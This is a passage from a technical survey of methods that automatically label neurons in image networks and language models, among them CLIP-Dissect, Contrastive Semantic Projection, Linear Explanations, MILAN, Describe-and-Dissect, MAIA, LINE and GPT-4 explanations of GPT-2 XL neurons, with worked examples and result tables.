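Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using Mobile-CLIP as the image-text model. A search for "person" found a neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin. A search for "watermark" found neurons that responded to text over images. No neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford.

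Three of the neurons that contributed to the class "ox" matched none of the expected concepts. The researchers inspected these neurons' top images by hand and found that they responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen. To test whether such features affect the output, they generated pictures that contained them but no ox. When a picture contained only an Indian person, only a palm tree or only a cart, the network's score for "ox" made it easy to tell from real ox pictures. But when all three appeared, "ox" was among the network's five most likely classes in over half of the pictures. This test supports the labels more strongly than the search does, because it doesn't depend on Mobile-CLIP's similarities.

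Averaging can mislabel polysemantic neurons. If half of a neuron's top images show mushrooms and the other half show water towers, the average lies between the two groups, and the nearest text may describe neither. Using more images can also add noise, because images that activate the neuron less count as much as the top ones.

### Subtracting what contrasting images share

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (April 2026) combines SemanticLens with FALCON's idea of contrasting images. It addresses the wrong labels that can result when things often appear together. If a neuron responds to cartons and many cartons in the dataset have cats in them, a method that uses only the top images may label the neuron "cat".

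For each top image, the method finds the most similar image, according to CLIP, on which the neuron's activation is below its mean. Let p be the embedding of the top image and n that of its contrasting partner, both scaled to length 1. The method subtracts the part of p that points in the direction of n:

v = p − γ(p · n)n

The setting γ determines how much of this part to remove, from none at 0 to all at 1. The method then adds the results for all the pairs, weighting each by the activation of its top image, and chooses the candidate label most similar to the sum.

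In a simplified space with one direction for cartons and one for cats, the top image might have the embedding p = (0.6, 0.8), which is mostly cat. Its partner, a cat without a carton, has the embedding n = (0, 1). The dot product p · n is 0.8, so full subtraction gives v = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0), and the best label changes from "cat" to "carton". With γ = 0.5, the result is (0.6, 0.4). The best label is still "carton", but half of the cat component remains.

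The paper compares the new method with three others on two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders. It generates pictures from the labels of the 200 neurons or latents with the highest mean activation in each. A unit's score is its average activation on the pictures generated from its label, as a percentage of its maximum on the probing images. All methods in the table chose labels from the same list of ImageNet-21k class names, and the new method used full subtraction.

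| Units | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens | Linear Explanations | Contrastive Semantic Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 36.2% | 35.3% | 34.6% | 37.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.1% | 28.2% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| Autoencoder with a fixed number of active latents | 53.2% | 50.4% | 53.7% | 57.2% |
| Autoencoder with a sparsity penalty | 33.4% | 29.0% | 29.2% | 34.7% |

The new method scored about one to four percentage points higher than CLIP-Dissect, usually the next-best method. The differences within a single network are often small compared with the uncertainty, but they were statistically significant when all the units were tested together. The average for SemanticLens on the ResNet-50 fell from 28.2 to 24.2 per cent when it used 100 top images instead of 30, while the average for the new method fell by only about 1.5 points. Weighting images by their activation probably helps limit this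 drop.

Better candidate labels made a larger difference. The researchers showed a vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, a grid of each unit's top images and added its suggestions to the list of labels. This raised the new method's score on the ResNet-50 from 34.4 to 39.1 per cent. When the model also saw the contrasting images and had to suggest what they lacked that the top images had, the score rose by a smaller amount, to 41.2 per cent.

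The subtraction gave one latent a more accurate label than other methods did. The latent's top images nearly all contained spiders, and other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". The contrasting images contained spiders and insects but no webs, so subtraction led to "spider web". Pictures of spider webs activated the latent strongly, but pictures of spiders did not.

Subtraction can also remove too much. For a latent that responded to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals in the same landscape. Full subtraction removed much of the embedding's animal content, and the label became "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, the label was "African elephant". The best value of γ depends on how closely the contrasting images resemble the top ones, and the paper gives no principled way to choose it.

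### Fitting the whole range of activations

These methods explain only a neuron's strongest responses. In contrast, Linear Explanations predicts the activation on every image as a weighted sum of concepts. The explanation "3 × dog + 2 × cat" stands for

predicted activation = 3 × P(dog | x) + 2 × P(cat | x)

where P is the probability that the concept is present in image x. A picture that certainly shows a dog and no cat has a predicted activation of 3, one with only a cat has 2, and one with both has 5. If the presence of a dog is uncertain, with a probability of 0.5, and there is no cat, the prediction is 1.5. A logical formula such as "dog OR cat" would treat all the pictures with either animal alike.

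The probabilities can come from human labels or from SigLIP. With labels, each P is 1 or 0, and the method is supervised. With SigLIP, it is unsupervised and computes

P(c | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(s(x, c) + b)))

for each concept c. Oikarinen and Weng chose the constants a and b so that the probabilities agreed as closely as possible with the class labels of ImageNet images, including broader classes such as "animal". They did this once and used the same constants for every neuron. The calibration still relies on human labels, but not on labels for the concepts in a new probing dataset.

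Finding the weights takes two stages. The first fits all the concepts at once by minimising

‖wᵀP − q‖² + λR(w)

where w contains one weight per concept, P is the matrix of probabilities and q the neuron's activations. The term R(w) is a penalty on large weights, which makes most of them zero. In the second stage, the method builds a shorter explanation one concept at a time. It tests the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights, adds the one that improves the predictions most, and refits the weights. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no addition raises the correlation with the real activations by more than 0.02 on images kept apart for this check. The check guards against the overfitting that affects long logical formulas. For one late layer of a ResNet-50, explanations with SigLIP contained 4.7 concepts on average.

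One neuron in this layer shows how the result differs from a single label. CLIP-Dissect called it "lobster". With human labels, Linear Explanations gave

2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47

where decapod crustaceans include crabs and lobsters, and the constant is the predicted activation when neither concept is present. The formula includes the wind instruments that the single label leaves out. But it predicts at most 2.92 for a crustacean, while the neuron's highest activations exceed 6. This is because the weights reflect the average activation on pictures of crustaceans, and many of those activate the neuron only moderately. A linear explanation therefore describes typical responses better than extreme ones.

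A weighted sum also assumes that concepts contribute independently. It can't express that a neuron responds only when a dog and a cat appear together, unless that combination is on the list as a concept. The second stage considers the concepts with the highest weights, which favours those that raise the activation over those that suppress it, so a label like "water AND NOT blue" would be hard to recover.

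The choice of image-text model and concept list affected the results. Oikarinen and Weng measured the correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out images. The average was 0.38 with SigLIP and a list of 8,438 entries, made up of class names, Broden concepts and common nouns. Replacing the list with the 20,000 common words from CLIP-Dissect lowered the average to 0.36, and using only the ImageNet class names lowered it to 0.34. With the original list but CLIP instead of SigLIP, the average was 0.32. A longer list was not always better, possibly because many common words are vague and the 20,000-word list lacks the precise names of things in ImageNet.

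### Missing words, specialist images and inherited errors

A method that chooses from a list returns the best available label even when the right one is missing. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, one ResNet-101 neuron responded to green sports grounds. When the candidate labels were based only on the top images, the paper's method chose "miniature golf" and Linear Explanations chose "jade green". Once "green court" was on the list, the paper's method chose it, but Linear Explanations still chose "jade green".

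A minimum score can prevent some bad labels. For CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng suggest treating a neuron as uninterpretable if its best score is 0.16 or lower. Their evaluators rated labels above this threshold 0.75 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and those below it 0.53. About 70 to 78 per cent of the neurons in two networks scored above the threshold. As with Network Dissection, however, a neuron may score too low only because its concept isn't on the list. Someone could inspect these neurons by hand, as Dreyer and colleagues did with their unlabelled neurons, and add any concepts they recognise to the list.

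Specialist images cause further difficulties, because CLIP's training covers ordinary pictures much better than, say, astronomical ones. For a study of skin lesions, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* used a version of CLIP made for dermatology. General vision-language models tended to suggest non-medical labels, so the researchers used GPT-5.2 to suggest labels instead. The pictures were also so alike that the average similarity between top and contrasting images was 0.96. Full subtraction then leaves a vector only 28 per cent as long as the original and removes much of the useful information. With labels suggested from both sets of images, the correlation between SigLIP-style scores and activations was 0.22 with full subtraction and 0.25 with γ = 0.5.

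The contrast still helped with some of these units. Several methods labelled one latent "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the pictures were taken. Contrastive Semantic Projection, whose contrasting images were close-ups of the same kind, labelled it "longitudinal nail streaks" instead. But someone with medical training would have to judge whether such a label is useful, and the paper includes no human evaluation.

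Errors in the image-text model are harder to notice, because they can produce plausible labels. CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron in the first layer of a ResNet-152 "zebra", although it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater", although "blue" would be closer. Zebras are striped and underwater pictures are blue, so CLIP's scores for the label and the simpler feature rise together. The method also missed that a third neuron responded to white backgrounds. CLIP-Dissect ignores where in an image a neuron responds, which contributes to such mistakes.

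Contrasting images can help separate stripes from zebras only if the dataset contains suitable ones, such as zebra-like animals without stripes. Contrastive Semantic Projection also uses CLIP both to find these images and to choose the label, so a distinction that CLIP represents poorly can affect both steps. Testing the neuron on striped shirts and plain horses would provide evidence that doesn't depend on CLIP's similarities.

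## Writing free-text descriptions of image neurons

A method that picks from a list of candidate labels can choose "green court" only if the list contains it. A captioning model avoids this limit by writing its own descriptions, which can also express relations that few lists include. For example, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* shows a neuron that responds to patches of grass only when they are near animals.

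### How MILAN chooses a description

MILAN starts from a neuron's 15 most-activating images. In each image, a mask marks the region where the activation is in the neuron's top 1 per cent. A network trained on ImageNet converts the marked regions into numbers. It uses both early and late layers so that the numbers reflect textures as well as objects. A second network, the captioner, then writes descriptions word by word, using all 15 images at once.

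The likeliest description is often a vague one. MILAN therefore looks for the description d that has the highest pointwise mutual information with the set of marked regions E:

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for an arbitrary neuron. If a description fits any image, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the score is close to zero.

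Suppose the captioner, given the crosswalk neuron's images, assigns a probability of 0.06 to "objects" and 0.03 to "white stripes on a road". Ordinary captioning would output "objects". But if people use "objects" for 5 per cent of all neurons and the longer description for 0.02 per cent, "objects" scores log(0.06/0.05) = 0.18 and the longer description scores log(0.03/0.0002) = 5.01.

The full penalty tends to produce broken sentences because it also discourages common words such as "the". MILAN therefore multiplies log p(d) by 0.2. It collects 50 descriptions to which the captioner assigns high probability and keeps the one with the highest weighted score. In the example, the scores become −2.21 and −1.80, so the specific description still scores higher, but by much less.

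### Moving the human labelling

MILAN estimates both probabilities with networks trained on MILANNOTATIONS, its dataset of human descriptions of about 20,000 neurons from seven image networks. For each neuron, three online workers looked at the top images and each summarised the highlighted regions in one sentence. At 8 cents each, the 60,000 descriptions cost about $4,800. MILAN therefore needs human labels for the captioner's training data instead of the probing dataset, and its results depend on how well the captioner generalises to neurons unlike those the workers described.

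The researchers tested this by withholding some neurons from training and comparing MILAN's descriptions of them with the human ones. They used BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are, so related words count as partial matches.

| Captioner trained on neurons from | Tested on neurons from | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of a network | The rest of the same network | 0.28–0.52 |
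| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Convolutional networks | A vision transformer | 0.34 |
| Networks trained on ImageNet | Networks trained on scenes | 0.30 |
| Networks trained on scenes | Networks trained on ImageNet | 0.33 |
| Classifiers | Image generators | 0.34 |
| Image generators | Classifiers | 0.27 |

The scores on new kinds of network are similar to the lowest scores within a network, so some of what the captioner learned transfers. In another test, which withheld one whole network at a time, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, compared with 0.27 to 0.34 without its penalty for common descriptions.

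These scores are weak evidence of whether the descriptions are correct. Two people describing the same neuron agreed only weakly, with average BERTScores of 0.17 to 0.27 depending on the network. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) found that using the word "depictions" for every neuron matched MILANNOTATIONS better than any method's descriptions did. They conclude that the dataset is too noisy to be a standard of correctness. The MILAN paper presents its tests mainly as a sanity check of the captioner.

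MILAN's mistakes also went beyond wording. It described one neuron as responding to "noodle dishes", though the person who inspected the neuron had listed animals, food, instruments and other objects. It labeled a neuron for sea life "similar color patterns", and one for crowds "athletes", apparently because it described the scene around the highlighted region.

MILAN's vocabulary was also narrower than "free text" suggests. In the tests on withheld neurons, it used about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600 in the human descriptions. Broden has more concepts than MILAN used words, although MILAN can combine its words into phrases.

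### Using the descriptions to audit and edit a network

Some ImageNet researchers blur the faces in the training images to protect privacy. To find out whether networks trained on these images still respond to faces, the MILAN researchers searched the neuron descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", then inspected the matching neurons by hand. They found 142 face neurons in 12 networks trained on blurred images and 213 in the corresponding networks trained on ordinary ones, so blurring reduced the number by only a third. A few of the remaining neurons seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. The counts may be too low, since the search misses any face neuron that MILAN described in other words.

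For the editing experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a flawed classifier, a ResNet-18 with ten classes, by writing the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. Its accuracy was 58.8 per cent on test images with randomly chosen class names, most of them wrong, compared with 69.9 per cent on images without misleading text.

MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Deleting 13 of these, starting with those that mattered least on ordinary images, raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points. When the researchers deleted neurons in the same order from all 1,024, the gain was less than one point, so the descriptions helped to identify the right neurons. However, the researchers used the misleading pictures to decide how many neurons to delete. Without that information, the gain was 3.1 points.

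### Describe-and-Dissect

Bai and colleagues argue that a captioner trained on a small set of neuron descriptions is unreliable on unfamiliar neurons. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, combines general-purpose models without any training.

1. Crop the strongly activating regions of the top images and add the crops to the probing dataset. For one neuron, the crops showed only blue, while the whole images showed that the blue was water.
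2. Caption each of the most-activating images and crops with BLIP, an image-captioning model. GPT-3.5 Turbo then summarises what most of the captions share in five candidate descriptions.
3. Generate ten pictures of each candidate with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and run them through the network under study. The neuron's activations on these pictures help to select the final description.

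The selection score for candidate j is

score(j) = (N − rank(j)) × similarity(j)

where N is the number of candidates. To find the rank, the method orders all the generated pictures by activation, squares the positions of each candidate's five best pictures and averages the squares. The candidate with the lowest average has rank 1. The similarity is the average CLIP similarity between the candidate's pictures and the neuron's original top images.

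Suppose the five best pictures of "crosswalk" are in positions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, and those of "striped surfaces" are in positions 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The averages of the squared positions are 15 and 62. If these are the two lowest averages among five candidates, "crosswalk" ranks first and "striped surfaces" second. If their similarities to the original images are 0.7 and 0.8, "crosswalk" scores (5 − 1) × 0.7 = 2.8 and "striped surfaces" scores (5 − 2) × 0.8 = 2.4. The final description is "crosswalk", even though the pictures of striped surfaces look more like the original images.

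Online raters preferred Describe-and-Dissect's description to those of three older methods, including MILAN, for about half of the neurons. In a separate test on a ResNet-50, the selection step raised the average rating only slightly, from 3.84 out of 5 for the first candidate to 3.97 for the selected one. Raters who judge a description by the neuron's top images, as they did in the main study, can't see when it fails on new images, so ratings may understate the step's value.

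Bai and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier of satellite images. It labelled 42 per cent of the neurons in one layer "fishing", but removing all of them did not change the accuracy on any class, most likely because these neurons hardly respond to satellite images. The probing dataset also included ImageNet and Broden, which could have supplied the fishing scenes. A description can therefore be true of a neuron's top images but irrelevant to the network's task.

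### MAIA, an agent that designs its own tests

Describe-and-Dissect generates images only once, after it has fixed its candidates. In MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model that accepts images acts as an agent. It writes and runs code, and can use the results of one test to choose the next.

*AnyBottle* (2026) includes a compact version of MAIA's instructions. The agent can retrieve a neuron's top images, generate new images from text, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's activation on any of them. The instructions tell it to experiment with one to three prompts or edits at a time and update its hypotheses based on the results. It stops when it is confident, or after 25 rounds.

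For the crosswalk neuron, the agent might start with the hypothesis "crosswalk" and generate images of a crosswalk, a striped carpet and an empty road. If the carpet also activated the neuron, the agent could edit the stripes out of a real photograph of a crosswalk. A fall in activation would suggest that the neuron responds to the stripes rather than the road. Few datasets contain two photographs that differ only in the stripes.

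The agent needs a capable model to run these experiments. MAIA originally used a vision version of GPT-4. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran it with the newer GPT-4o, which failed on the first attempt to describe about 10 neurons in a ResNet-50 and 20 in a vision transformer. Repeating the experiments added to the cost. Other vision-language models wrote code that didn't run, lost track of the images in long prompts or accepted only one image at a time.

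According to *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), MAIA originally had to put all the code for an experiment into a single function, but its successor, SAIA, removes this limit and can also reuse results from earlier experiments.

### LINE, a fixed loop of proposals and tests

LINE (April 2026) also learns from its tests, but it repeats the same steps instead of letting an agent choose them. Zaigrajew and colleagues argue that this makes it simpler and more transparent than MAIA. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, the five with the highest mean activation on real images and five chosen at random. It then runs ten rounds:

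1. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the scoreboard and proposes a new concept.
2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, makes five pictures of the concept with varied camera angles and lighting.
3. The network under study processes the pictures, and the neuron's mean activation becomes the concept's score.
4. The concept and its score go on the scoreboard for the next round.

At the end, the language model summarizes the three best concepts, and LINE tests the summary in the same way. The final label is the concept with the highest score.

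For one neuron in a ResNet-50 that classifies scenes, the scoreboard developed as follows.

| Stage | Concept | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | Dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | Barbell | 0.62 |
| Round 2 | Flat surface | 0.11 |
| Round 3 | Weightlifting | 1.46 |
| Round 6 | Iron | 0.23 |
| Round 10 | Weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | Table-based exercise | 0.66 |

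"Flat surface" was a reasonable guess after "pool table", but the generated pictures showed it was wrong. "Weightlifting" scored higher than any of the class names, so a search limited to that fixed list would have missed it. In later rounds, the language model proposed "dumbbell" and "barbell" again and otherwise kept to strength training, so its suggestions did not help explain why pool tables activated the neuron. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE can follow one concept of a polysemantic neuron and miss the others.

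Across the networks tested, the best label came from the language model for an average of 25 per cent of neurons and from the original class names for the rest. In 20-round runs, scores rose quickly for the first five or six rounds and hardly at all after the fifteenth.

All this makes LINE slow. It took between 381 and 534 seconds per neuron, and 88 per cent of that time went on generating pictures. LINE took 411 seconds per neuron on the scene-trained ResNet-50, so describing all 2,048 neurons in its last layer would take nearly ten days on one processor of the same kind. Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect needs only minutes to describe several layers.

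### Testing on pictures made for the purpose

Generated pictures can supply counterexamples that the dataset lacks, such as an aeroplane in a hangar. They also make the evidence for a label less circular, because the label wasn't based on them.

However, a high activation on generated pictures doesn't guarantee that the label describes the neuron's behaviour on real ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE's final labels with the best class names on the initial scoreboard, and the table gives the averages over six networks. The AUC measures how well the neuron's activations separate generated pictures of the label from random real ones. The correlation is between the neuron's activations on real photographs and SigLIP's score for how well the label matches each photograph.

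| Label | AUC with generated pictures | Correlation on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Best initial class name | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| LINE's final label | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE's three best concepts, joined with "and" | 0.96 | 0.072 |

Ten rounds of refinement improved the result on generated pictures but made almost no difference on real photographs. On three of the six networks, the correlation was lower after refinement. This is partly because LINE searches for the highest mean activation, which rewards concepts that produce extreme responses. Joining three concepts helped more with real photographs, probably because it covered more of what activated each neuron.

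The image generator also affects the test. A picture of weightlifting usually includes a person and a gym, and either might activate the neuron. Generators also differ in style, and images from an older version of Stable Diffusion produced significantly lower activations than images from the version LINE uses. If the generator can't draw a concept, such as the "weighted axis" that LINE once proposed, a low score doesn't show that the concept is wrong. This is a particular problem for medical and satellite images, which general-purpose generators may not draw accurately.

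Editing a real photograph keeps more of it natural. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an editing model to remove the labelled object from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation to almost zero. But the editor sometimes left the object in place or altered other things. It also changed the resolution of some pictures, which alone could lower the activation. Someone therefore has to inspect the edited pictures before trusting the result.

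### Descriptions that are too narrow, too broad or unstable

A method that can write any description may still choose the wrong level of detail. LINE's scoring favours narrow labels. LINE labelled one neuron in a vision transformer "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog. "Great Dane" came second with a mean activation of 1.28, while the summary "breed dog" averaged only −0.13. The neuron may still respond to most dogs, because the score depends on which breeds appeared in five generated pictures, and a broad concept is hard to test fairly with so few examples.

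Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions can also be too broad. Zaigrajew and colleagues give "various perched creatures" as an example, and think the cause is that the image crops given to the captioner are often unrecognisable. Bai and colleagues include whole images as well to reduce this problem.

An open vocabulary helps most when the right answer isn't a common word. Bai and colleagues replaced the captioner in Describe-and-Dissect with CLIP and a list of 20,000 words. The results were almost as good for the output neurons of a ResNet-50, but the single words were noticeably less expressive for neurons inside the network.

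Free text also makes neurons harder to compare, since two neurons that behave alike may get differently worded descriptions. The wording can even change for the same neuron. LINE, for example, samples its proposals at random because the language model otherwise tends to repeat itself. Two published results for one neuron both give the label "rapeseed", but one summary is "long shape" and the other is "seed shape". "Rapeseed" is an ImageNet class name, which LINE can find without the language model. Labels that the language model invents may vary more, so running the method several times and keeping the whole scoreboard is worthwhile, as Zaigrajew and colleagues recommend for audits.

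## Neurons in language models

Researchers label neurons in language models in the same two ways as neurons in image networks. Supervised methods use text in which people have tagged each word, for example as a plural noun or a past-tense verb. In unsupervised methods, a language model is given untagged excerpts that activate a neuron and writes a description of the neuron.

### Ranking neurons for a grammatical tag

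Network Dissection starts with a neuron and finds the concept that fits it best. Supervised methods for text usually start with a concept, such as "past-tense verb", and rank all the neurons in a layer by how closely they track it. A researcher who does this for every concept can also look up which one best fits a particular neuron.

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared six ways of ranking neurons. The simplest, called Probeless, scores neuron n for concept C by the difference between two averages:

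R(n, C) = μ(C) − μ(Ĉ)

where μ(C) is the neuron's mean activation on words with the tag, and μ(Ĉ) is its mean on all other words. Suppose neuron A averages 2.1 on past-tense verbs and 0.3 on other words, while neuron B averages 5.0 and 4.6. Neuron A scores 1.8 and neuron B only 0.4, although B is more active on the verbs. Another method uses IoU, with tagged words in place of outlined pixels.

Three of the methods train a linear classifier that uses a weighted sum of the layer's activations to predict whether a word has the tag, then rank the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. The methods differ in how they penalise large weights during training. Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which makes most of them zero. Ridge penalises the sum of the squared weights, which makes them small but rarely zero, and elastic net uses both penalties. If two neurons always have the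 same activation, lasso may give one of them all the weight and rank the other last, while ridge gives both the same weight. A neuron's rank therefore depends on the other neurons in the layer, whereas Probeless scores each neuron separately.

The sixth method fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the activations. It then adds neurons one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the prediction of the tag.

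### Comparing rankings by vote

Researchers usually test a ranking by training a new classifier on the top neurons alone. Fan and colleagues show that this is a poor test. In BERT, an early transformer, a classifier trained on 100 randomly chosen neurons identified parts of speech with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 95 to 98 per cent for neurons chosen by four of the ranking methods. The test also favours rankings that come from a similar classifier, and the ridge method did best at every number of neurons.

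They therefore scored each method by its agreement with the others. For each tag, they took each method's top 10, 30 or 50 neurons out of the 768 in a layer. (These neurons are the numbers in a layer's output vector, not the feed-forward units described earlier.) The overlap between two methods is the IoU of their lists, so two lists of 30 neurons that share 15 have an overlap of 15/45 = 0.33. Another score compares each method with a joint ranking, which places neurons higher if they are near the top of many lists. The table gives the averages for parts of speech in three layers of BERT.

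| Method | Average overlap with other methods | Overlap with the joint ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random choice | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Probeless also had the highest agreement with the joint ranking in eight of the nine combinations of model and layer that Fan and colleagues report for parts of speech. It shared up to 66 per cent of its top neurons with elastic net, but at most 30 per cent with IoU, which, like Probeless, works directly from activations. Between layer 6 and the last layer of BERT, the score for elastic net fell from 0.544 to 0.391, while the score for Probeless fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. Fan and colleagues say the last layer is difficult because its neurons are highly correlated.

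Agreement is only indirect evidence that a ranking is correct. Elastic net includes lasso's penalty, so it's unsurprising that the two share up to 64 per cent of their top neurons. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and outvote a better one. The agreement between Probeless and elastic net is more informative because they work differently. But all six methods use the same tags. If most of the past-tense verbs in the data end in "-ed", they may all give a high rank to a neuron that responds to this ending but not to "went". Every ranking also has a top ten, even when no neuron in the layer is specific to the tag.

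### How GPT-4 explained the neurons of GPT-2 XL

The method of Bills and colleagues needs no tags. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe it in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*.

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each from the training data through GPT-2 XL, and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Select the five excerpts that contain the highest activations.
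3. Give GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
4. Give GPT-4 the explanation and some new excerpts, without the activations, and have it predict the activation on every token. This step is called simulation.
5. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

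For neurons that activate on fewer than 20 per cent of tokens, the prompt in step 3 uses only the tokens with non-zero activations, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). Otherwise the prompt would consist mostly of zeros.

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example of a successful explanation. GPT-4 explained one neuron in the fifth layer as responding to citations, and the neuron activated on a new excerpt containing a reference to the Testament of Moses.

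For example, suppose the explanation is "days of the week" and the new text is "They met on Friday in Paris". The simulator predicts 10 for "Friday" and 0 for the other five words. If the real activations are 10 for "Friday", 2 for "on" and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is 0.98. If the real activation for "Paris" is also 10, the correlation falls to 0.62. Predicting 5 instead of 10 for "Friday" would change neither score, because correlation ignores overall scale.

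The score also depends on which excerpts the simulator receives. Most neurons activate rarely, so a few random excerpts may contain almost no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also used a mix of five top-activating and five random excerpts. The mix makes the score less variable but gives more weight to the neuron's strongest responses.

They also developed a score that measures the effect on the model's output. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give it as

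ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is the average change in the model's next-token predictions when the simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones. D(mean) is the change when the neuron's mean activation replaces them. If the changes are 0.02 and 0.10, the score is 0.8. A score of 0 means the explanation does no better than the mean activation. This test takes a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation after finding that it was a reasonable substitute.

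### What the scores showed

Bills and colleagues found explanations that scored at least 0.8 for over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, less than 1 per cent. The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and scores fell in deeper layers. Larger models were harder to explain. The researchers judged most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting". They found less obvious ones, such as neurons that respond to similes, by comparing the explanations with simpler baselines that use only individual tokens.

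Showing GPT-4 more than five excerpts hardly improved the scores, and including tokens with lower activations made them worse. This seems to conflict with the evidence from image networks that moderate activations matter. But a short explanation may be too short to cover a neuron's whole range, and explanations that concentrate on the strongest responses score better when the scoring includes top excerpts.

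Some of the low scores reflect GPT-4's limits, since human explanations scored higher. Asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, testing them, and revising the explanation also raised scores. Other results suggest that scores are also low partly because single neurons are hard to explain. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues searched one layer for combinations of neurons that would be easy to explain. These combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. But the search adjusted each combination to raise its score, so the figure may overstate how understandable the combinations are.

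### From GPT-2 neurons to sparse autoencoders

Later researchers kept the basic procedure but changed most of its details. Lee and colleagues made an early change to the prompt, replacing the long list of tokens and numbers with the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most-activating tokens. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 to 959 tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average simulation score rose from 0.172 to 0.212, and the average blind rating by five of the researchers rose from 3.49 to 4.31 out of 5. With GPT-4, a stronger model, neither measure changed significantly.

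Most of the studies since 2023 that Feldhus and Kopf list describe latents of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, usually in open models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that latents were much easier to interpret than neurons, even when the researchers kept only the most active neurons on each input. It also introduces five scoring methods that cost less than simulation. Feldhus and Kopf describe one inexpensive alternative, in which a language model decides only whether a text would activate the unit instead of predicting a value for each token. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with its method and Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

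Despite these changes, top examples are still used. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes latents of Gemma 2 from 32-token windows around their highest activations. It marks the most active stretch of each window, converts the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and has Gemini 3 Flash summarise the windows in one description. This differs from the 2023 procedure mainly in the unit, the prompt layout and the explainer.

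Other recent work adds experiments, as MAIA does for images. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use an agent that proposes competing explanations and writes prompts to test them. They report that this produces better explanations than a single attempt, both for Gemma 2 and for neurons in models whose weights are mostly zero.

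A more radical approach does without top examples. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders, in which one language model turns a layer's activations at a given token into text and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that text. Researchers have applied this method to three of Anthropic's Claude models. It describes everything the layer represents at that token, so it doesn't directly label a neuron. The descriptions are readable and informative, but they also contain false claims about the input, and more training didn't make these less frequent.

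### Does a neuron fire on all and only the described words?

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the best explanations from the GPT-2 XL study. They counted roughly 1,700 neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8 and drew 300 of them at random. They read each explanation as claiming that the neuron activates on all the words or phrases the explanation describes and on nothing else.

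An explanation of a neuron can fail in two ways, so the researchers built two sets of sentences. To find words that fit the explanation but don't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each into a sentence. To find words that activate the neuron but don't fit the explanation, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated it and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted. They also checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 per cent of them valid, and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

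They then calculated

precision = (described strings that activate the neuron) / (all described strings tested)

recall = (activating strings that fit the description) / (all activating strings tested)

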